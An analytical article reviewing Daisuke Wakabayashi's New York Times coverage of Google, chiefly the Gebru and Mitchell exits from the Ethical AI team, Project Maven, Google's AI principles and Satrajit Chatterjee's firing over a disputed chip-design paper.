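# Daisuke Wakabayashi's New York Times reporting on Google's Ethical AI team

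## Wakabayashi's work on Google and the team he reported on

Daisuke Wakabayashi is a business journalist who covered Google for The New York Times from 2016 to 2022. He wrote or co-wrote several articles about conflict among the company's artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and doubts among its executives. In the first, published on December 3, 2020, Metz and Wakabayashi (2020) reported that Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, said the company had fired her. Six days later, Wakabayashi wrote a solo article about an apology by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In June 2021 he described executives who were leaving or losing confidence in the company. In May 2022 he co-wrote a report that Google had fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher who had disputed a Google paper on chip design.

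People still discuss these articles because of what the Ethical AI team stood for. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Google had held the team up for more than three years as evidence that it took the harms of its own technology seriously. When the team lost its leaders, researchers began to ask whether technology companies can police themselves. That is the central question about corporate AI ethics, the research and rules on AI's harms produced by the companies that build and sell it. Wakabayashi wrote only part of the Times's coverage. Cade Metz, his co-author on the first article, had covered AI for nearly ten years, and Metz alone wrote *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2021), the Times's long background feature on the team.

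### A company reporter

Wakabayashi's background was in covering companies. He started at Reuters in 1999 and worked in Tokyo, Boston and Seattle, where he covered Microsoft. In 2008 he joined The Wall Street Journal in Tokyo, and his work on the 2011 earthquake and tsunami won him a journalist of the year award from the Society of Publishers in Asia. He then covered Apple for three years. The Times hired him to cover Google starting August 29, 2016. *NY Times hires Wakabayashi to cover tech* (Roush, 2016) quotes an editor's note praising his "aggressive coverage of Apple", including scoops on its plans for a car and a watch.

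Wakabayashi no longer reports on Google. He moved to Seoul in 2022 to write about business and economics in Asia, and in February 2026 the Times made him its Asia business editor. Ellen Pollock, the paper's business editor, announced the appointment in a memo that Roush (2026) published in *NYTimes taps new Asia editor for biz news desk*.

In the memo, Pollock singles out one article from Wakabayashi's years covering Google. On October 25, 2018, he and his colleague Katie Benner reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of the Android phone software, a $90 million exit package when he left in 2014. A Google employee who had been in a relationship with Rubin had accused him of sexual misconduct, and the company's own inquiry had found the accusation credible, but Google had kept all of this quiet. Fleishman (2018) noted in *Google Paid Android Inventor Andy Rubin $90 Million to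 Keep Quiet* that the company did not deny the substance of the story, and that its chief executive and head of personnel afterward told staff by email that Google had fired 13 senior managers for harassment. Rubin said the article contained "numerous inaccuracies about my employment".

The case gives a fair idea of how Wakabayashi worked. The story depended on the result of a confidential inquiry and the terms of a private deal, which only insiders knew. He and Benner got this information out of the company and then asked the company to respond. Readers can't check this kind of reporting themselves, so the company's response is an important test of it, and here the response did not refute the main facts. Pui-Wing Tam, who oversees the paper's technology coverage, called Wakabayashi "a fearless digger" in the same memo.

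On November 1, a week after publication, more than 20,000 Google employees around the world walked out of their offices, and Wakabayashi shared the byline on the Times's report of the protest. The organizers' five demands included an end to pay inequality and to forced arbitration, the contract terms that keep employees' complaints out of court. Google dropped forced arbitration for its employees in February 2019. It also agreed to report on sexual misconduct cases, but only internally. Fortune (2019) reported in January on a shareholder complaint accusing the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, of letting Rubin resign quietly after the inquiry found against him.

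Pollock credits the article with having "sparked" all this, which seems right if the word means that it triggered the events but was not their only cause. The walkout followed within days, and its organizers addressed the $90 million directly. Fortune, in its feature on Google's "civil war", described anger that had been building for months over secret business decisions, the treatment of marginalized employees and harassment on internal message boards. Some of that anger came from an earlier dispute, which Wakabayashi had also covered.

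### The Pentagon contract and the AI principles

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret drone video. Wakabayashi shared the byline on at least three Times articles about the employee revolt that followed. The first, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018), appeared on April 4 of that year and reported that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter asking Pichai to pull Google out of Maven and adopt a policy that it would never build "warfare technology".

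In the second article, *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*, published on May 30, Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi (2018) took a longer view, giving the protesters' case and then some considerations against it. They pointed out that better analysis of drone footage might spare civilians, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to give up on AI because one supplier left. Two days later, in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported that the company had given in.

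The Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), an unsigned account of the same decision, reports that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff at a weekly meeting that the company would let the contract lapse in 2019. Gizmodo reported the news first. By then about 4,000 employees had signed the petition and a handful had resigned. The contract was small, worth $9 million according to one official and perhaps $15 million over 18 months according to an internal email, but a Google official in Washington had expected it to grow to $250 million a year. So the protest cost Google more in potential revenue than in current revenue. Greene also said that the company would soon publish principles on its use of AI.

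Google published them on June 7, 2018. They consist of seven objectives for AI applications and four kinds of application that the company said it would not pursue. The four are:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and recruitment. The Times covered the announcement the same day, and Slashdot's *Google Promises Its AI Will Not Be Used For Weapons* excerpted the Times report without its byline.

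Three of the seven objectives matter for the later dispute. Google committed to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, to be accountable to people, and to uphold high standards of scientific excellence, which it tied to "open inquiry, intellectual rigor, integrity, and collaboration". An employee who studied bias in Google's products could reasonably read this as a description of her job, but the principles gave her little to rely on in a dispute. The accountability section covers feedback and appeal for people affected by AI systems, and the principles contain no rules on which research employees may publish or who decides when a manager and a scientist disagree. According to the same Times report, Google, like other labs, might hold back research it thought others would misuse. That is a narrower ground for withholding a paper than the one Gebru and her managers would argue over.

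Employees and outside researchers still appealed to the principles. Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, described an open letter asking Google to support ethics research in line with its own principles. More than 1,400 people signed it within two days of Gebru's exit, nearly 600 of them Google employees.

For a while the principles seemed to constrain the business. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Fortune (2018) reported that Google said it disliked the terms and could not be sure the work would fit the principles. Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Around a thousand people signed a protest letter this time, but Nolan (2026) found in *Employee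 revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that management was unmoved.

### Google Brain and the Ethical AI team

The Ethical AI team belonged to Google Brain, the company's AI research lab. Jeff Dean, an early Google engineer who had built much of the technology behind the search engine, led the lab. He later led all of Google's AI research, which employed more than 3,000 people by 2021. Google merged Brain with its sister lab DeepMind in 2023. Like university scientists, Brain's researchers published papers and spoke at academic conferences, but Google first had to approve their work through its internal paper review.

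Margaret Mitchell joined Google from Microsoft in 2016. In her first months, she looked for ways to change how Google developed its products so that they would do less harm to particular groups. Some colleagues were enthusiastic, but others complained about her to the personnel department. Mitchell told Bloomberg that a representative had called her unlikable and aggressive. Google said it found no evidence of this. In 2017, two colleagues who shared her interest asked her to manage them, which began the Ethical AI team. Alex Hanna, who later joined the team, said it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google was "feeling particularly magnanimous."

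Google began recruiting Gebru late the same year. She was finishing a study with Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. According to Metz's summary of the results, the programs were wrong about 1 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women Microsoft's error rate was about 21 percent and IBM's was 35 percent. Gebru had co-founded Black in AI, an organization for Black researchers in the field. In December 2017 Dean and another research manager, Samy Bengio, attended a dinner the group hosted in Long Beach, where Dean pitched her on joining Google. She had reservations because friends at the company had told her about harassment and discrimination, and because she thought Google was offering her too junior a level. Mitchell persuaded her by inviting her to co-lead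 the team, and she started in September 2018.

The team grew to about ten people, who published research and advised Google on its products. Mitchell and Gebru wrote an open letter, signed by 25 AI researchers, calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Inside Google, Mitchell had to bring in people two levels above her before colleagues would take advice as minor as saying "facial analysis" instead of "facial recognition". In spring 2020, Gebru wanted to study whether skin tone affected how well software detects pedestrians, using data already made public by Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company. Google's lawyers told the team to talk to Waymo first, and the talks lasted months. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be reliable and accurate.

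Gebru learned from such episodes that outside attention could influence people at Google. When she could not change things from inside, she told Bloomberg, "sometimes our strategy was to get papers out externally". Publication was one of the team's main means of influence, and Google controlled it, which partly explains why a dispute over one paper could become so serious.

The paper was about language models, which are AI systems that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to process or produce language. In a common form of training, a program hides a word in a passage, has the model assign a probability to each word that might fill the gap, and adjusts the model so that the right word gets a higher probability next time. After enough repetitions, the model can sort, complete or write text. Metz and Wakabayashi explained in *Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper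 Highlighting Bias in A.I.* that the training material includes thousands of books, Wikipedia entries and other online documents, and that because some of it is biased or hateful, the output may be too.

By 2020 Google's language model BERT helped produce many of its US search results, so any fault researchers found in language models might also be a fault in the company's best-known product. Dean had steered Gebru toward the subject. In a performance review that spring he helped her win a promotion, and by her account his only suggestion was that she help colleagues developing large language models follow the AI principles.

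### Protest and restriction before December 2020

Relations between Dean and the team's leaders had been difficult almost from the start. Late in 2018, after Wakabayashi's article on Rubin, Gebru and Mitchell met Dean over lunch and complained about a colleague whom people at another institution had accused of sexual harassment, about women holding lower positions than less qualified men, and about managers leaving women out of meetings. Dean said he would look into the harassment claims but disputed that there was any systematic pattern. This account comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees and academic researchers, many of them unnamed. Google said many of the accounts were inaccurate. Even so, the break of December 2020 seems to have been about more than a single paper.

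Meanwhile, protests had become frequent across the company, and management had become less patient with them. The Benton Institute's *Daisuke Wakabayashi*, a page summarizing his articles, includes one about hundreds of employees who objected to a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China. By July 2019, four of the seven main organizers of the walkout had left, and two organizers said that Google had retaliated against them. The company had long let staff argue freely in meetings and on message boards, but now began to restrict what they could discuss at work. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize.

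On December 2, 2020, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces US labor law, accused Google of illegally monitoring and then firing two employees involved in labor organizing. That evening, Gebru wrote on Twitter that she had lost her job.

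## The reports on Timnit Gebru's and Margaret Mitchell's exits

Metz and Wakabayashi published their article the next day, December 3. They had read an email Gebru sent to colleagues on December 1 and the draft of the language-model paper, neither of which Google had released. They also interviewed Gebru and quoted outside researchers who criticized Google. A company spokesman declined to comment, so Google's side came from an email Jeff Dean had sent to staff that morning.

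According to the reports, Gebru and her co-authors submitted the paper to an academic conference. A Google manager then demanded that she withdraw it or remove her name and those of the other Google employees. She refused to do either without more discussion, and wrote that she would resign after a suitable period if the company could not explain the demand and address her other concerns. Google answered that it could not meet her conditions, accepted her resignation with immediate effect and cut off her company email.

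Metz and Wakabayashi attributed nearly all of this to Gebru. Dean confirmed much of it in an email, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that he and Megan Kacholia, a vice president of Google Research, had decided against the paper after the authors had submitted it, and that Gebru had set conditions for staying. He mainly disputed that she had been fired, writing, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google."

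### What the paper argued

The paper began in September 2020, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Wired's long reconstruction of the affair (Simonite, 2021). Gebru messaged Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to ask whether she had published anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and they decided to write something together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from the Ethical AI team. They drew on earlier studies and ran no experiments of their own.

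MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) identifies four main risks in a draft that Bender gave its reporters.

- **Cost.** By one earlier estimate, training a version of BERT produced 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as a round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco. An extreme case, in which software also searched for the best design for the model, came to 626,155 pounds. Gebru and her co-authors argued that such models mostly benefit rich organizations, while climate change hits marginalized communities hardest.
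- **Training text.** The problem goes beyond racist and sexist language. People with little internet access leave little text behind, so a model's output reflects the habits of richer countries. The models also miss recent changes in language, such as the vocabulary that the Black Lives Matter movement has tried to establish. And when a data set is too large to document, nobody can check it properly for bias.
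- **Research effort.** Companies can make money from models that manipulate language well without understanding it. Researchers therefore put less work into systems that might understand language, or that do well with small, carefully chosen data sets.
- **Fluency.** The output reads as though a person meant it, which makes it useful for deception and makes mistakes harder to notice. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, which led to his arrest.

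As published, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) recommended that developers weigh environmental and financial costs first, document their data, and look for research directions other than ever larger models.

Metz and Wakabayashi focused on the argument about bias and on BERT's role in Google's search engine, which may be why managers cared. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, added another commercial motive: BERT ran best on processors that Google rented to cloud customers, so Google gained when other companies adopted it.

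Much of the criticism was already familiar, which weakens this explanation. Kahn noted that OpenAI had discussed some of the same problems in its paper on GPT-3, a much larger language model, even though GPT-3 was its only commercial product. An academic who saw the paper by Gebru and her co-authors after submission told Simonite it was "middle of the road".

### Dean's case against the paper

Dean objected to the paper's quality and to how the authors had submitted it. He wrote that they had shared it a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks for internal review. But in her December 1 email to colleagues, Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before the writing began, that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment, and that her manager had approved it. Dean conceded in his own email that someone at Google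 had approved the submission, so he and Kacholia overruled a decision the company had already made.

Dean's complaint about quality was that the authors had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. The draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that it mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias but argued that these did not go far enough. Dean may have had a point about bias, since measuring it is different from reducing it. Simonite also reported that one of the paper's eight sections left out newer work on energy use.

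Still, authors normally deal with missing citations by adding them. Bender said she was open to suggestions. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* says the conference accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's exit, so outside reviewers were evidently satisfied.

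Simonite's account of how Gebru learned of the objections makes Dean's case look weaker still. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to her but not send it, which he did on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document contained no specific edits. The complaints were that the authors handled topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems they described. Gebru sent a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper.

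These objections concern how the paper made the technology look, so they fit Gebru's charge of censorship better than they fit Dean's email. But Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper, or why. Some people at Google suspected a turf battle with other teams that worked on responsible AI and were closer to the product groups.

### Fired or resigned

The 2020 article is less clear about why Gebru lost her job. Its headline attributes this to the paper, while its opening sentences attribute it to her email and her criticism of Google's approach to minority hiring and of bias in AI. *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*, in the Los Angeles Times, also draws on an interview with her that day, and its headline gives yet another cause.

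Much of the confusion comes from Metz and Wakabayashi writing as though Gebru had sent one email on December 1, when she had sent two. In the first, to Kacholia, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave once she had time to make sure her team would cope.

The second email went to an internal mailing list, Google Brain Women and Allies. Platformer published the text, which contains no offer to resign. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, saying that no leader faced consequences for failing to hire women. She cited the treatment of her paper as an example of Google silencing people like her. Anyone who read only the Times article could easily conclude that she had threatened to resign in front of hundreds of colleagues. They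 also would not learn that she had offered to take her name off the paper, which met part of Google's demand.

Kacholia answered on the evening of December 2, while Gebru was on vacation in Texas. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, according to Simonite. She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru first heard the news from a member of her team, who asked whether she had resigned.

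The paper started the dispute, and the second email gave Google a reason to end it quickly. Google has some basis for calling this a resignation, since Gebru had written that she would leave if it refused her conditions, and it did refuse them. But she had not offered to leave that night, and Google also cited her conduct, which it had no need to do if it was only accepting a resignation. "Fired" seems the better word for what Kacholia did, although Gebru's conditional offer to leave had given her the opportunity. Metz and Wakabayashi sensibly attributed the word to Gebru in their first-day report, and six months of further reporting by others did not overturn their order of events.

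Metz and Wakabayashi made a smaller error in saying that Gebru was a researcher at Stanford when she helped write the 2018 study of facial-analysis software. She had moved to Microsoft in the summer of 2017, and Quartz listed her as a Microsoft researcher when the study came out. The mistake is understandable because she and Joy Buolamwini tested the software in April and May 2017, before the move.

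It does obscure a useful comparison, though. Microsoft's product was among those that did badly in the study, and Gebru had given her bosses little warning. According to Simonite, a product manager asked her some questions, and the research lab then promoted the Times's coverage of the study on its homepage. So at least one large company had let her publish criticism of its own technology.

The article correctly reported that Gebru had six co-authors, four of them at Google. Bender (2021) named all seven in slides for *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. The published paper lists only four, including Mitchell under the thinly disguised name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The other three Google authors are missing, so the company partly got what it wanted.

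### Pichai's apology

Employees had meanwhile begun signing the open letter in Gebru's support. They wanted Dean and the others involved to explain the decision to the Ethical AI team and the public, and Fortune quoted their demand for "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom". On December 4, MIT Technology Review reported more than 1,400 signatures from Google employees and 1,900 from people outside the company. By December 9, Kahn reported, more than 5,300 people had signed, over 2,200 of them at Google. The letter eventually had 2,695 signatures from Google employees and 4,302 from others.

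On December 9 Sundar Pichai apologized in a memo to the whole company, and Wakabayashi reported the apology in the Times under his byline alone. Axios had obtained the memo first, for *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020), and a Google spokesperson confirmed its authenticity to The Hill for *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*. Wakabayashi mainly added context. Newser repeated the Times's observation that the affair touched on "two thorny subjects" for Google, the risks of AI and the lack of diversity in its workforce.

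Pichai wrote that the reaction to Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and led some employees to question their place at Google, and he was sorry "for that". He accepted responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". NDTV noted that he called her exit neither a firing nor a resignation. He promised a review that would consider "everything from de-escalation strategies to new processes". He did not say that Google had been wrong to block the paper or to end her employment, and he named nobody as responsible.

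Gebru replied on Twitter that the memo contained "no plans for accountability" and more "gaslighting". She read it as an apology for how events had played out, not for what Google had done to her. She also objected to the talk of de-escalation, which she thought cast her as an angry Black woman.

Ifeoma Ozoma, who had raised complaints of her own before leaving Pinterest, also criticized the press. She told Axios that its reporters and others had presented the memo as an olive branch, when she saw it as a public relations effort that misdescribed what had happened. Her criticism is a fair warning about any article that reports an apology, since a company can apologize for people's distress without admitting to the act that caused it, and a reader who sees only the headline may not notice.

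### Mitchell's firing

Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021. The Times reported the firing the same day, but the article appears to be by Cade Metz alone, so it should not count as Wakabayashi's work.

Mitchell wrote "I'm fired" on Twitter, and this time Google confirmed the firing, but they disagreed about the reason. Google said that an investigation had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies. Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that, according to the company, she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems.

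Mitchell said she had used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, the script retrieved notes about alleged discrimination that Mitchell had kept in her own work account. These versions may all be true, since notes about colleagues' behavior could well contain their private data. It is harder to judge from outside whether copying the notes was a serious breach or a pretext for firing her. Mitchell had publicly criticized Google since December and belonged to the new Alphabet Workers Union. When Google first suspended her access, the union said it was concerned about retaliation. Her lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

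Before firing Mitchell, Google locked her out of its systems for five weeks, according to Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Simonite dates the company's announcement of her suspension to January 20, which would make it slightly over four weeks. During that time, Google put Marian Croak, one of its most senior Black executives, in charge of its teams working on responsible AI, including the one Mitchell and Gebru had led. While Gebru was working on the language-model paper, Croak had said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy, but the dispute broke out before Gebru could send one.

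Also on February 19, Dean told staff that the review Pichai had promised was over. He said he was sorry that Google had not handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity". Google would now consider progress on diversity when assessing executives, double the human resources staff who worked on keeping employees, and change how it dealt with certain departures. The first measure addresses a complaint in Gebru's email to the mailing list, that leaders had no incentive to hire women.

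Google was less responsive to her complaint about paper review. She had asked the company to reveal who had judged her work and to make the process more transparent. Dean instead promised researchers firmer guidance on "Google's research goals and priorities". A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other internal experts.

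Some researchers already thought company lawyers had too much say. After Gebru's exit, the lawyers changed another paper about large language models, and Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on it, complained in a long internal email. He wrote that they had played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's own technology.

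## The reports on departing executives and on Satrajit Chatterjee's firing

David Baker, an engineering director who had worked on trust and safety, resigned from Google after 16 years because of how it had treated Gebru. Reuters reported his departure in early 2021, and AI News (2021) quoted his resignation letter, in which he wrote that Gebru's firing had "extinguished" his desire to stay.

Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, resigned on April 6. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that he had lost some of his responsibilities in February, when Google moved the Ethical AI team under Marian Croak. Both women considered him an ally. His email to staff, which Bloomberg obtained, mentioned neither of them, so any link between his exit and theirs is an inference, though a reasonable one.

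Wakabayashi does not appear to have written an article about departures from the AI groups, though he interviewed Baker for an article on Google's management in general.

### Complaints about Pichai

In that article, published on June 21, 2021, Wakabayashi reported that some executives thought Google was declining even as its profits grew. Fifteen unnamed current and former executives described a bureaucratic company that avoided risk and worried too much about its image. They blamed much of this on Pichai, who in their view took too long over decisions and let staff conflicts fester.

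The strongest evidence was a 2018 email, which five people described to Wakabayashi. In it, more than a dozen vice presidents warned Pichai that big decisions took too long and that feedback from people at their level was often ignored. They did not criticize him directly, but the five people said the message was that Google needed more decisive leadership. So the discontent was at least three years old and extended well beyond a few departing executives.

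The count of departures is less persuasive. Wakabayashi found from LinkedIn profiles that at least 36 of Google's roughly 400 vice presidents had left since the previous year, which he called a significant brain drain. If he counted from January 2020, that is about 6 percent a year. He gave no figure for other companies, and Google said its rate had been steady for five years.

Wakabayashi used Gebru's exit as an example of Pichai's reluctance to act on staff conflicts. He wrote that Pichai at first stayed out of the fight, and later promised to restore trust but maintained that Google had not fired her. Baker said that Google should admit its mistake, and blamed its "lack of courage with its diversity problem" for his loss of enthusiasm. The example fits the charge of avoiding unpopular positions, but it does not show that the company was slow, since Kacholia ended Gebru's employment a day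 after receiving her conditions and Pichai's memo followed within a week.

Google declined to make Pichai available but arranged interviews with nine current and former executives, and Wakabayashi gave them a good deal of space. Caesar Sengupta, a former vice president, wished Pichai would decide faster but thought he got nearly all his decisions right. Sameer Samat, who had pushed for Google to buy the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit, said the talks took about a year partly because Pichai had spotted problems Samat had not fully considered. Pichai had also been quick to send staff home at the start of the pandemic.

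Some readers found the article's evidence weak. In a Daring Fireball post titled *The New York Times*, John Gruber called the opening "far juicier than the meat of the article warrants" and suggested that Pichai's critics simply missed a less focused Google. One of the critics' main examples was Pichai's refusal to buy the online-shopping company Shopify, but Google denied ever seriously discussing the purchase. Pixel Envy's *Some Google Executives Wish Sundar Pichai Would Make Decisions Faster* called the examples "feeble" and suggested that the sources might be executives annoyed that Pichai had not answered their emails.

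No evidence supports that guess about motive, but the complaint about the examples is fair. Besides Shopify and Fitbit, the main example was a search for a general counsel that took more than a year. Abril (2021), in *Alphabet's reserved boss is causing a stir*, added that former employees had told her similar things in 2019, and that investors did not seem to mind. The company's market value had risen from about $900 billion to $1.67 trillion since Pichai took over Alphabet, Google's parent, in December 2019.

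### What the chip-design paper claimed

Eleven months later, in The New York Times' *Another Firing Among Google's A.I. Brain Trust, and More Discord* (May 2, 2022), Wakabayashi and Metz reported that Google had fired Satrajit Chatterjee, who had led a challenge to the chip-design paper. The reference list of *AlphaChip (controversy)* on Kris Yotam's wiki credits both reporters, and Android Police also identifies Wakabayashi as a co-author.

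The paper concerned one step in laying out a chip. A modern chip contains large components called macros, such as blocks of memory, and millions of much smaller ones called standard cells. Engineers must position all of them before wiring them together, and the positions affect the chip's speed and power use.

Google's system placed the macros one at a time on a grid, and other software then filled in the standard cells. A formula scored the result using quick estimates of wire length, wire crowding and component density. The system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to make choices that score higher. Google trained it on 20 sections of its own chips and reported results on five others. Communications of the ACM quotes the central claim that the system produced usable layouts in under six hours, while human experts needed months.

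Chatterjee had a doctorate in chip-design software from Berkeley and had worked at Intel. Google asked him to find out whether it could sell or license the method. *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023), from his later lawsuit against Google, gives the fullest account of his doubts. The complaint gives only his side, but he swore to it under penalty of perjury, and it quotes many internal emails.

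He thought the comparisons were unfair. By his account, the developers adjusted their system separately for each chip section but ran commercial tools on default settings. More than a third of the runs with one commercial tool failed, and the developers counted those as wins for Google. Even so, their system came first on only 13 of 20 sections, and that took eight different versions of it.

Chatterjee's team also tested simulated annealing, a much older method that starts with some arrangement and makes random changes to it. It keeps the changes that improve the score. It also keeps some that lower it, which helps it escape from mediocre layouts, but does so less often as the run goes on. In March 2021 the team reported that the two methods reached similar scores on most sections, and that annealing did better on crowded ones. Annealing was also faster and did not need Google's special AI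 processors. A member of the group that had built Google's system repeated the experiments and got consistent results.

Chatterjee seems to be wrong in stating that an earlier version of the paper contained no comparison with simulated annealing, since *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one. Whether that comparison was fair remains in dispute.

Chatterjee also feared that exaggerated results would help Google close a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million with a company that sold chip-design software. In September 2020 Anna Goldie, one of the paper's two lead authors, suggested telling the company that Google's system had "compared favorably" with its tool. If Google added that it did not want to turn the system into a product for now, she wrote, the company would assume that the advantage was not so large. Chatterjee wanted Google to say outright that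 the advantage was not so large. On this evidence, Goldie's suggestion was evasive, but it falls well short of proving the fraud he alleged.

### The rebuttal and the firing

After the chip-design paper appeared in June 2021, Google allowed Chatterjee and several other researchers to work on a reply, titled *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*. On public test designs, Chatterjee and his co-authors found that RePlAce, a program from university researchers, produced layouts with 26 percent better wire length than Google's method and needed about 100,000 times less computation. They also found that six hours of simulated annealing beat Google's method after it had 48 hours of general training and six more on the specific chip.

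The team submitted the reply to what Google called a resolution committee, which rejected it months later. Wakabayashi and Metz reported that the researchers then wanted to take the matter to Pichai and Alphabet's board, arguing that the rejection violated Google's AI principles. Soon afterward Google told Chatterjee that he no longer worked there.

This account came mostly from four unnamed people. Google confirmed in writing that it had "terminated with cause" Chatterjee and had declined to publish the reply. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president, said the reply did not meet Google's standards. Google and Goldie also said that the chip-design paper had not needed the full approval process because it was a revision of earlier work, in effect conceding that it had not gone through that process.

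Google did not confirm the rest, including the plan to approach the board and the claim that Google had dropped two authors from the earlier version who shared Chatterjee's doubts. Reuters published a separate report the next day, which The Star ran as *Google faces internal battle over research on AI to speed chip design* (2022). When Android Police asked for comment, Google had nothing to add and pointed to Wakabayashi's summary of the story on Twitter, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought the article was badly wrong.

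Chatterjee later supported most of the sources' account. He named the missing authors as Anand Babu, his former manager, and Sungmin Bae, who worked for him. He also alleged that the committee's chairman reported up to Jeff Dean, a co-author of the chip-design paper. If so, the committee was poorly placed to judge a challenge to that paper.

But his complaint also makes the reason for the firing less clear than it looked in the Times. Google had given him a written warning in April 2021 for making "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct" against colleagues. He had already emailed Pichai about the paper in June and July of that year, so only the threat to go to the board was new. And the personnel department had opened another inquiry into him on March 14, 2022, nine days before the committee turned down the reply. (He gives the date of his firing as May 23, which must be a slip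 for March 23, since he sued on May 6.)

Wakabayashi and Metz mentioned neither the warning nor the accusation of fraud, so a reader could easily assume that Google fired Chatterjee simply for questioning a paper. Chatterjee says Google has since acknowledged in court that it fired him for making baseless accusations of fraud. If so, the dispute is mainly about whether the accusations were baseless.

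Goldie defended the research to Wakabayashi and Metz, saying that Nature had put it through peer review and that Google had used the method for chips running in its data centers. She also said that Chatterjee had asked to manage the project in 2019, that she and her co-author Azalia Mirhoseini had turned him down, and that he had since waged "a campaign of misinformation" against them. His lawyer, Laurie Burgess, answered that some of the paper's authors were defaming him to shut down scientific discussion, and accused Dean of suppressing unfavorable data. Dean did not respond to the reporters.

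A grudge would not make Chatterjee's measurements wrong, though Goldie may be right that he held one. A member of her own group reproduced his team's results, which is hard to reconcile with her statement that he could not substantiate his criticism.

### Whether it was a "familiar pattern"

Wakabayashi and Metz wrote that the case followed "a familiar pattern of dismissals and dueling claims of wrongdoing" among Google's AI researchers. They also stated as fact that Google had fired Gebru, whereas a year earlier Wakabayashi had attributed the word "fired" to her.

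Chatterjee complained that a piece of software did not work as well as Google said it did, whereas Gebru had written about the harms of language models and criticized Google's record on hiring women and minorities. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) blurred this distinction by describing Chatterjee as at least the third researcher forced out after clashing with Google "over the use of AI", since he had no objection to using AI to design chips.

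The managers also treated Gebru and Chatterjee differently. In November 2020, Megan Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw her paper and endorsed a colleague's email defending Chatterjee as a "skeptical researcher". Bengio, Gebru's ally, accused Chatterjee of undermining his colleagues behind their backs.

The cases are more alike in how Google handled the papers. In both, Google refused to let employees publish research that reflected badly on its technology, and fired a researcher who kept objecting. Both times, the employees appealed to scientific principles that Google had announced but gave them no independent way to enforce. According to Chatterjee, the chip-design paper was submitted to Nature in November 2020, the same month Google stopped Gebru's paper. Dean later justified stopping her paper partly on the grounds that she had not allowed enough time for review, yet Google sent out the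 chip-design paper, one of Dean's own, without the usual review. Google said this was because the paper revised earlier work, but by the time of submission, Chatterjee's team had told Dean and the lead authors about results that contradicted it.

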